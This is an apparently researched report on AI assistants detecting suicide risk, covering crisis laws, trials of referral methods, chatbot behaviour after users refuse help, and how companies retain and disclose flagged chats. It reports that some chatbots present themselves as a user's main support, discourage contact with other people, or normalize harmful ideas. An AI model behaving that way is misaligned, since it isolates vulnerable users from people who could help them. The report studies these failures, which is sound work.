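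A person reviews every Trusted Contact notification before OpenAI sends it, and the company aims to finish each review in under an hour. That is quick for human review but could still be too slow for someone in immediate danger, and the target doesn't show how long reviews actually take. The target also covers only people who have chosen a contact.

Reviewing alerts can be hard on the reviewers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to help make ChatGPT less toxic. They helped build a filter rather than respond to people in danger, and their pay doesn't indicate what reviewers earn today. But both jobs expose people to disturbing text day after day, and a tired or numbed reviewer may make worse decisions about users.

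People other than safety reviewers also read conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. The bereaved woman's remark about not wanting to wake up could therefore reach a stranger even if no safety system flagged it. The stranger's job would be to judge ChatGPT's answer, and they would probably never contact her.

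### Laws that require detection

Companies have mostly chosen these responses for themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast companies with clinicians, who accept a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when to act, including when to involve the police. Some governments now require companies to detect certain risks, but American laws require only a mild response.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, deal with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. China's internet regulator published broader draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The table shows the American laws as enacted and the Chinese rules as drafted, so the final Chinese text may differ.

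| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must detect | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Users' emotions and dependence, including extreme emotions and addiction |
| What must follow | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Intervention and, if a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, a human takeover and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
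| What the company must report | Yearly number of crisis referrals and its protocols, from July 2027 | No regular report | Safety assessments for large services |

California's law forbids a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law's main requirement doesn't use the word "detect," but an operator can't make these referrals without some way of recognizing such thoughts. New York's law explicitly requires reasonable efforts to detect them.

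California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. New York's covers systems designed to simulate an ongoing human-like relationship. Neither law was written mainly for general-purpose assistants, and it is uncertain whether they cover ChatGPT and Claude. But these assistants can remember users and talk about their feelings, so their makers have reason to act as if the laws apply.

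The American laws encourage companies to set low thresholds. California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it carries no comparable penalty. That may be the right incentive for a response this mild.

California's reporting rules are less well designed for judging whether detection works. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and their reports may not contain personal information about users. But they only have to count the referrals they issued, not estimate how many were unnecessary or how many people they missed. A company could therefore report a high total by showing a crisis line number to every sad user.

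China's draft would intrude much further on adults than the two American laws, under which the bereaved woman would see a phone number. It would require companies to assess users' emotional state and reliance on the service, even if nobody had mentioned suicide, while protecting their privacy. In some conversations, a person would also have to take over and contact someone the user knows. The woman might then have to explain to her sister something she had chosen to tell only a machine.

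## Whether detection helps people in crisis

An assistant that notices a person in danger may or may not help them, depending on what it writes next, who gets involved and how the person responds. The evidence gets weaker at each step, yet crisis laws and company policies are both based on the assumption that noticing leads to help.

### What people tell only an assistant

The strongest argument for detection is that some people tell an assistant what they tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, the policy analyst mentioned earlier, was one of them. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that in the fall of 2024 Sophie complained of poor sleep and anxiety, which her parents attributed to job hunting. Sophie first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving, and she died in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found her conversations with a ChatGPT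 therapist named Harry.

Rottenberg let her friends and therapists see very little. If any of them had known what she was typing, they would have had a chance to act.

But better detection might not have been enough. ChatGPT had already recommended a crisis line, and it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess suicide risk, and that AI tools don't provide that connection. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. If so, the assistant helped create the secrecy that makes detection seem necessary. Nobody can check this, because Rottenberg might have confided in no one without ChatGPT.

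Her reticence was not unusual. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues described earlier, about half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. 62% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry someone. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least some of them had someone to confide in and chose not to. Another 28% had thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help.

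Three quarters of the participants said AI was often or very often helpful or a relief, and 3% said it was often or very often harmful. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more harm. Over half of all participants had seen a chatbot normalize something harmful, discourage them from talking to other people or reinforce an ungrounded belief, as had 90% of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year. The survey relied on participants' own recollections and could not include anyone who had died.

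### Noticing a crisis and replying well

The claim that detection helps people has three parts: the system notices the crisis, it replies well, and the person is better off as a result. The Ash audit and the other accuracy studies described earlier address the first part, and companies' most prominent results address the second.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards. In ordinary use, it estimated a drop of 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health emergencies and about 80% for emotional dependence. Clinicians also rated 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

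OpenAI reported that in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that fell short of its standards dropped from 23% to 9%. It did not give the starting rate in ordinary use, and it did not report whether users who received the better replies were more likely to seek help or less likely to hurt themselves.

Noticing a crisis doesn't guarantee a good reply. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Some prompts included labels identifying this content, and some included a protocol for responding, developed with clinicians. Another model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

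The labels made models more willing to engage but did not reliably reduce faults, whereas the clinicians' protocol did reduce them. In two of the models, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. Those models then refused less often, but in several cases their replies became riskier. Most of the eight models are small or old, so current assistants probably make fewer mistakes. The results still suggest that a company could improve its classifier considerably without improving its assistant's replies.

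Replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played five invented clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. The clinicians then rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

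The more risk factors a client had disclosed, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking about the problem. A person who has just admitted something painful could easily take this as rejection. Because every message added a risk factor, the study can't show whether the greater risk or the longer conversation caused the change. It also tested only one model, which was less capable than the leading assistants even in 2025.

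### When the user says no

Most tests stop once the chatbot has recommended help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what happens when the user refuses it. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

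In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, nearly always naming a specific service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

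The models that kept recommending help were not always the ones that asked about the user's safety. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through about eight refusals on average and asked about safety in 91% of its later replies.

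Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This could comfort someone who feels alone, but it could also make it easier for them never to tell another person. Reiley had a similar fear about her daughter.

Almost none of the chatbots tried to find out why the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 173 (2%) asked what was getting in the way. A user who refused because they feared the police would usually get either the same advice again or no further advice, depending on the chatbot.

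In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. It is unclear whether this is a step backward. A tenth suggestion to call a helpline might finally persuade someone or convince them that the chatbot isn't listening, but the test couldn't measure either effect because the user was scripted. The researchers also tested the models without the safety features that companies add to their apps, such as the helpline banner on Claude.ai.

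### Persuading people to use a crisis service

Assistant companies have not published results on whether detection helps people, so the evidence has to come mainly from other settings. The most relevant experiment took place on Koko, an app where people described stressful situations and other users responded. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) covered 1,580 people whose posts were flagged as a possible crisis by Koko's classifiers, with help from human moderators.

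Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked a randomly assigned group, about half of them, how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% answered "very likely". Those who gave another answer could choose from a menu of reasons. The most common were that they just wanted to chat (53%) and that they didn't want the police called (43%). The app then responded to the reason they chose, for example by telling people who feared the police that emergency visits follow fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines.

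Several hours later, the app asked participants whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that received the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the other group. But only 41% of participants answered. If those who didn't answer are counted as not having used a service, the rates are 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one more person using a crisis service for every 23 flagged.

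This is encouraging for such a simple intervention, which involved no third party and left the decision to the user. But the trial measured whether people said they had used a service, not whether they were safer afterward. Koko collected no ages during the trial, but the average age in a separate survey of its users was 18, so the results may not apply to older adults. One of the researchers co-founded Koko.

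The trial also didn't test detection itself, because Koko flagged both groups and showed both the list of services. To measure the benefit of a flag and a helpline number, it would have needed a third group that received neither. There are good ethical reasons not to withhold a helpline number from people in crisis, but this means that showing one, the most common response to a flag, hasn't been tested directly.

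A user's denial may not be enough to show that a flag was mistaken. Of the people who told Koko that they weren't in crisis and later answered the follow-up question, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Some may have denied a real crisis. Others may have tried the service out of curiosity or because the app had shown it to them.

A later trial failed to reproduce the main result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, adapted Koko's approach for a self-test on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. They randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline. One group received a message about their own reason for holding back, and the other received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked through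 to the helpline, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People who received the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later. Because the service is anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether they contacted it.

The two trials differ in ways that might explain the results. The Dutch researchers asked both groups what was holding them back, so only the tailored message differed, while on Koko only one group got the questions. If being asked is what helps, the Dutch trial would not have shown it. The Dutch trial also counted immediate clicks, which are harder to exaggerate than later answers to an app but leave out anyone who called the next day instead.

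The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues also raises doubts about referrals. Participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). When it had suggested a friend, relative or peer, the odds that they had contacted someone they trusted were twice as high. This association may not be causal, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend or relative to someone who has mentioned being close to one. But suggesting a trusted person would be easy to test, and it addresses the worry about being a burden more directly than giving a phone number does.

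Reaching a helpline also doesn't guarantee further care. A US study of the national crisis line, summarized in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found that 44% of the suicidal and crisis callers who were given a referral went on to use mental health care. These people had chosen to call and had spoken to a counselor, so the figure is probably lower for people who only see a banner.

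### Contact from a trained person

The evidence is better when a person follows up. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomized trials with 9,552 participants. The interventions included phone calls, postcards, brief therapy and safety plans. In a safety plan, a person and a clinician write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

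Across the 23 trials that measured further suicide attempts, these interventions reduced them (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 11 would with the intervention. Suicidal thoughts also decreased slightly. The evidence didn't establish that the interventions led more people into mental health services, so the benefit may come from the contact itself.

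These participants had all attempted suicide and sought treatment, and most of the trials recruited through hospitals or clinics. The contact usually came from a service that knew about the attempt. An unexpected message from a technology company about something a user typed in private could have a very different effect. The results best support using an assistant to help willing users reach someone who will keep in touch.

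REACH VET, a program for US military veterans, is closer to automated detection because an algorithm selects people who haven't asked for help. The Veterans Health Administration introduced it nationally in 2017. It uses health records to identify the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated suicide risk. Clinicians then review each patient's care and try to contact them, and may offer a safety plan or closer follow-up. By the end of 2018, clinicians were reaching about 61% of the patients flagged.

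In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after. They compared this change with that of patients just below the threshold and of similar groups from before the program began. These comparisons matter because people flagged at their worst tend to improve anyway.

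The REACH VET program was associated with more completed appointments, more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and 5% fewer patients with a documented suicide attempt, but not with fewer suicides. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no association with fewer suicides. Their two-year estimate was 8% fewer suicides, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 24% more. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

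REACH VET may save some lives even if the studies can't show it. But *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports that the algorithm misses 98.1% of suicides among the agency's patients, so even a perfect response to every flag could reduce those deaths only slightly.

An assistant might identify some people, such as Rottenberg, whom health records miss. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the veterans' program REACH VET has clinicians who have patients' medical histories and contact details and can change a prescription or arrange an appointment. If the program's benefits come mainly from these steps, an assistant that only flags a user and shows a phone number is unlikely to match them.

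### When help becomes force

Some responses can leave a person worse off. The best evidence concerns involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied 16,630 adults in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, at their first evaluation for involuntary hospitalization. Emergency physicians evaluated them and hospitalized 78%.

The researchers relied on the fact that patients usually saw whichever physician was free, and that some physicians were much more likely to hospitalize than others. Directly comparing hospitalized patients with released ones would be misleading, because the hospitalized patients were probably more ill. Suppose that strict physicians hospitalize 90 of every 100 patients and lenient ones 65, and that the two groups of patients are otherwise alike. If the strict physicians' patients have 0.25 more deaths per 100, the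 25 extra hospitalizations must account for them, so each one raises the patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point on average.

The researchers found that in cases where physicians might disagree about whether to hospitalize someone, hospitalization raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to about 5.9%. Earnings fell, and more people used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. Outpatient care and use of prescribed medication did not clearly increase. The researchers suggest that losing work and housing outweighed the benefits of treatment.

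The result applies only to these judgment calls, an estimated 43% of cases. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. Patients whom every physician would hospitalize might benefit. The study covered one county with a relatively high hospitalization rate, and excluded children, people over 64 and anyone with an earlier evaluation. Its method assumes that the choice of physician affected patients only through the decision whether to hospitalize them.

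An alert from an assistant can lead to this process even if the company never calls the police. In Allegheny County, relatives and friends made almost half of the requests for evaluation. They call a public hotline, an official approves most requests, and the police then take the person to a hospital. A frightened sister who receives a notice through Trusted Contact could make the same call. Physicians might well disagree about cases that begin with a few ambiguous messages, although nobody has studied this.

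The Allegheny study can't show the effect of the police visit itself, because patients in both groups had already gone through the process that brought them to the hospital. Evidence on police welfare checks is thin. Saltz and Leibowicz relay warnings from people they consulted, including some with experience of suicidal crises, that emergency interventions can be risky, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. These warnings raise a serious concern, but they don't show how often visits cause harm or save a life. A company deciding whether to call the police has no good estimate of how likely a visit is to prevent a death during a suicide attempt, or of the harm it could do after a false alarm, when it can't help.

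### Which responses have evidence of benefit

The table sets out the best outcome evidence for each response.

| Response | Evidence that people are better off |
|---|---|
| Better replies from the assistant | None on safety; users' own reports are mostly positive |
| Helpline number alone | No comparison with showing nothing |
| Asking why someone won't call, and responding to the reason | More reported use of crisis services in one trial, no more clicks in another |
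| Suggesting a friend or relative | A survey association only |
| Follow-up by a trained person | Fewer further attempts among people treated after a suicide attempt |
| Clinical outreach after an algorithm's flag | Fewer documented attempts, but no measurable drop in suicides |
| Notice to a chosen contact | None |
| Police welfare check | None, and reports of harm |
| Involuntary hospitalization in borderline cases | More deaths in one county |

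The lack of evidence on whether detection helps matters less when the response is a helpline number, which places almost no burden on the user, than when it is a notice that reveals a secret or a police visit that can be dangerous.

Saltz and Leibowicz raise the possibility of treating chatbots as gatekeepers. In suicide prevention, gatekeepers are ordinary people trained to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. This role fits the evidence better than that of an alarm system. Current assistants are good at referring people to help but, as the refusal test showed, they do little to find out what would persuade people to accept it.

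Such an assistant would ask the bereaved woman whether she felt able to talk to anyone, and what made that hard. She might answer that her sister is grieving too, which no classifier could have inferred. The man with a plan is harder to help. The best-supported response is continuing contact with a trained person, but he has told nobody about his plan, and he would have to accept the offer.

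## What is stored and who can obtain it

A conversation that triggers an alert can leave records that last for years, even if nobody acts on the alert. Suppose the bereaved woman tells an assistant one night that she would rather not wake up, then regrets it in the morning and deletes the chat. Deleting the chat removes the transcript, but the company may already have made other records from it.

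### Seven records from one conversation

| Record | What it might contain | If she deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Her words and the assistant's replies | Usually gone within 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Flag | A mark showing that software detected a risk | Not stated |
| Score | The number that triggered the flag | Anthropic may keep some scores for seven years |
| Reviewer's notes | A person's reasons for acting or not acting | Not stated |
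| Safety summary | A short note about earlier signs of risk | Not stated |
| Memory entry | "Lost her husband in the spring" | May remain |
| Training copy | The text without her account details | May remain |

Few conversations would produce all seven, and not every company makes each kind.

OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so a memory can outlast the chat it came from. To remove a fact completely, the woman would have to delete the memory, the chat and any file or connected app that contains it. If she chose "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT would refer to the subject less often, but the original source would remain. Files can also outlast a chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so if she had uploaded her diary, a saved copy might still be in her ChatGPT library.

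Copies used for training are the hardest to remove. OpenAI's 30-day deletion does not apply to chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Anthropic excludes deleted chats from future training, but their text stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained on it.

Some records are outside the company's control. If the woman had turned on Trusted Contact and a reviewer had decided to alert her sister, OpenAI would have sent her sister a brief notice by email, text message or app. The notice would have given the general reason for the alert but no part of the conversation, and it would remain on her sister's phone even if the woman later deleted her account.

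Companies can also store an assistant's private reasoning. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries, "personalized insights" and the model's thinking steps among the data Google collects. If those steps included speculation about whether a user was suicidal, and Gemini then answered normally, Google might store a guess that the user never saw.

### How long the companies keep them

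The comparison below draws mainly on the Google notice, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Meta is harder to compare because it sets no fixed retention periods. It decides case by case how long it needs information, according to the policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The table covers personal accounts, and employers' accounts often have different terms.

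| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No fixed period |
| After a flag or human review | Possibly longer if OpenAI bans the content or account | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, and up to 7 for their scores | Up to 3 years for chats a person has reviewed, even if the user deletes them | Longer if needed for safety or to prevent harm |
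| Training | On by default, but the user can turn it off | If the user allows it, with copies kept for up to 5 years | On while the Keep Activity setting is on | Meta may use messages to improve its AI |
| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans, but not near mental-health topics | None | Chats not used for ads | Chats used for ads, except those on health and other sensitive topics |
| What the user can delete | Chats, files and memories | Chats | Chats and other activity | Prompts and remembered details |
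| What the policy leaves unsaid | How long flags, scores and safety summaries last | How long scores last for users who break no rule | How long crisis signals last | How long any of these records last |

Anthropic can keep a score for up to five years after the conversation it was based on is deleted. A score reveals less about a person's private life than a transcript does, and keeping it may help the company recognize repeated abuse. However, nobody can check whether the score was right after the transcript is deleted.

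It is unclear whether this rule applies to people in distress. Anthropic's two- and seven-year retention periods are for chats flagged as violating its Usage Policy, and telling Claude about one's own suicidal thoughts is not obviously a violation. The company does not say what happens to the scores from the classifier that triggers its helpline banner. Its earlier wording was broader and clearer. Anthropic said it kept safety scores for seven years "for all products", without limiting this to flagged chats.

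An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also let the company train its safety models on conversations flagged for safety review, even if the user had not agreed to training. A conversation flagged by mistake could therefore have been used to train later models.

Google's three-year rule applies to any chat that a person has read, sensitive or not. Google separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but keeps related details such as language, device type and location. If a user turns off Keep Activity or chooses a temporary chat, Google normally keeps the chat for 72 hours. During that time, it may still use human reviewers to protect users and the public. Google does not specify whether a temporary chat that a reviewer has read is then kept for three years.

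At OpenAI, staff and contractors may read users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user has not opted out. OpenAI says it logs every access. The list does not include checking whether a user is in danger, although Trusted Contact reviewers do this. Users who have opted out of training may still release a whole conversation for training by rating a reply with a thumbs up or down, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

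OpenAI states in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, which seems to conflict with its use of safety software to look for suicidal intent and mania. The wording resembles that of California's privacy law, which gives people extra rights when a company uses sensitive data to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI may consider a risk estimate a safety measure rather than a characteristic, but most users would probably read the statement as a promise that no such estimate exists.

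### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads do not appear near conversations about mental health, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. But if a user has ad personalization and memory turned on, past chats and memories can help determine which ads they see. OpenAI does not say whether a memory that someone has slept badly since a death could be used to choose an ad when they later ask about mattresses.

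Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize posts and ads. TechRadar reported in *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* that users could not opt out. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Meta made an exception for conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects.

To keep ads away from mental-health conversations, a company's software has to classify what people talk about, and the protection fails whenever the software misses such a conversation. But the company does not need to keep the classification once it has chosen an ad.

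Meta also uses conversations to develop its products. Meta (2025) tells people who chat with businesses through its AI that it may use their messages to improve the AI. Trained staff review stored voice recordings from Quest headsets. Meta changes the pitch to disguise the speaker's voice, but reviewers can still hear what the person says. Users can delete remembered details, but Meta warns that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if they have discussed it recently.

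Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. Google does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and says it will tell users clearly if that changes. Either company could change its policy while old conversations are still on its servers.

### What a transcript reveals without a name

Removing a user's name and account details protects the user only if the remaining text does not identify them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model could learn from the text of one conversation.

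One study used 240 profiles from a US national health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude played each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4 and was instructed to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without seeing the profile and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, job, mental health conditions and use of counseling, with up to three guesses for each.

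On average, the model's first guesses recovered 33% of a profile, or about seven facts, and all three guesses together recovered 41%. In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts, and in 108 it guessed all six.

The last two results sound more alarming than they should because a fact counted as exposed if any of the three guesses was right. The scale of distress has only three levels, so three different guesses are certain to include the right one. By a stricter measure, the model's first guess about the person's mental health conditions was right in 93% of conversations.

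Even that figure is probably too high for real users. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with transcripts of real counseling sessions and found evidence of mental health conditions in 98% of the simulated conversations but 58% of the real sessions. If the model's first guesses were equally accurate on the real sessions, it would identify the conditions in about 55% of them.

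The simulation may underestimate how easily someone could recognize a user. Evidence of the user's age appeared in 47% of simulated conversations and 88% of real sessions, and evidence of their sex in 25% and 86%. In the most exposed profile, the model guessed that the user was a 43-year-old married woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression. A colleague might recognize her from that description alone.

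Exposure was almost the same at every level of distress. People with mild problems may reveal as much as people in serious trouble, or the simulated users may have talked similarly because their instructions described all of them as going through a difficult period.

The study also cannot show how much of the information was inferred rather than disclosed, because the researchers counted a fact as disclosed whenever the model found enough evidence to guess it, whether or not the user had stated it. Their results measure what can be learned from a transcript, including things the user was happy to reveal.

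### Police, courts and employers

Police can demand some of these records with a subpoena, a formal order that often does not need a judge's approval, or with a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, they generally need a warrant for the content of recent messages but can get basic account details with a subpoena. Congress wrote the Act with messages between people in mind, so lawyers can dispute how it applies to a conversation with software.

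The Act defines content to include information about the meaning of a message, which arguably covers a risk score for suicidal intent. But a prosecutor could argue that the score is the company's own record about an account, and such records have weaker protection.

Companies can also volunteer information. The Act lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data, in compliance with the law, to protect the safety of users or the public. It may also do so if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

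In a divorce or custody case, the other side is more likely to demand the chats from the user than from the company. Many users can comply more easily because ChatGPT's settings let them export their whole history. Deleting relevant chats after a lawsuit begins can lead to penalties for destroying evidence. Since 1996 the federal courts have recognized a privilege that protects what patients tell their psychotherapists, but no established privilege covers what users tell an assistant. A father who tells a therapist about suicidal thoughts may be able to keep that conversation out of court, whereas the same words typed to ChatGPT could be used to argue that he is an unfit parent.

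Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access the content of its users' conversations, so an employer may not need any legal process to obtain them. If the bereaved woman used her work account that night, her employer could find what she wrote even though no safety system flagged it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also stop a company from deleting records. A litigation hold is a duty to preserve anything that may be evidence in a lawsuit, and it overrides the company's normal deletion schedule.

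In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. People with covered accounts who deleted a conversation about their mental health that summer could not have it erased, because of a lawsuit they had no part in.

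OpenAI opposed the order on privacy grounds and told users that the order did not affect whether the company trained its models on their chats. The court ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of September 26, 2025, and OpenAI returned to its normal 30-day deletion. Chats already preserved under the order remained on hold.

In November 2025, after the order ended, the magistrate judge told OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Because the sample was random, almost all of the chats probably had nothing to do with newspaper articles, and some were presumably about users' mental health. De-identification and a court order restricting who could see the chats provided some protection, but the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that removing names leaves much of a person's story intact.

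In lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on mental health, users or their families usually have to use transcripts of the conversations to prove that ChatGPT harmed the user. OpenAI acknowledges that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in a public court.

### Breaches and data sharing

Outsiders can also get records without permission. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. A title such as "Coping after a suicide attempt" would be revealing even without the conversation.

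In the worst known breach of mental-health records, a hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy centers. In 2020 the hacker demanded money from the company and then from individual patients, threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. A company that runs an AI assistant may have better security than Vastaamo had, but it holds the conversations of many more people. Deleting conversations sooner would reduce how much a thief could take.

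In two American cases, organizations shared data deliberately. Crisis Text Line is a nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. In January 2022 Politico reported that the nonprofit had shared data from those conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and expected some of Loris's revenue to support the charity. The charity said it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service.

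After several days of criticism, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. No evidence emerged that anyone had used the data to identify a texter. Many people objected anyway, because they did not think someone in a crisis could meaningfully agree to a long legal document or would expect their messages to help a business handle customer complaints. An AI company that reuses flagged conversations to improve an unrelated product could face the same objection even if it removed every name.

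The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in March 2023 that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had promised to keep users' health information private and then given some of it to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. The information included email addresses, which made users easier to identify, and answers to an intake questionnaire. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had used the fact that people had been in therapy to help Facebook find similar people to advertise to.

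BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising. An email address was sensitive in this case because it came from a list of people seeking therapy. A list of accounts flagged for suicide risk would be sensitive for the same reason, even if it contained no messages or scores.

Data can also change hands with a business. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer users' personal data to a successor if it merges, goes bankrupt or sells a service. When data is kept for longer, users therefore have to rely on whoever might own the data several years later, as well as on the company that collected it.

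### European law on inferred health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data. Companies can often justify using ordinary personal data by their "legitimate interests". For special categories, they also need an Article 9 exception, such as the person's explicit consent, and legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. Google lists legitimate interests as its legal basis for keeping Gemini safe and does not name an Article 9 exception in the same list.

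Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it difficult for a company to argue that a guess about someone's mental state is not health data.

In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their partners' names for publication online. It held that the names were special-category data because they could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it held that the protection applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

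By this reasoning, a suicide-risk estimate could be health data even if it is wrong and the company never intended a diagnosis. The novelist's false flag would be protected just as an accurate one would. A flag on someone who had asked for advice about a suicidal friend would be protected too, because the record would suggest something about that person's own health.

Article 9 restricts such estimates without banning them. Explicit consent would permit them, but the person most in danger might refuse it. Another exception allows a company to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This fits an unconscious patient better than a suicidal ChatGPT user who can still answer a question. EU or national law can also permit processing for a substantial public interest, so the rules may differ between countries.

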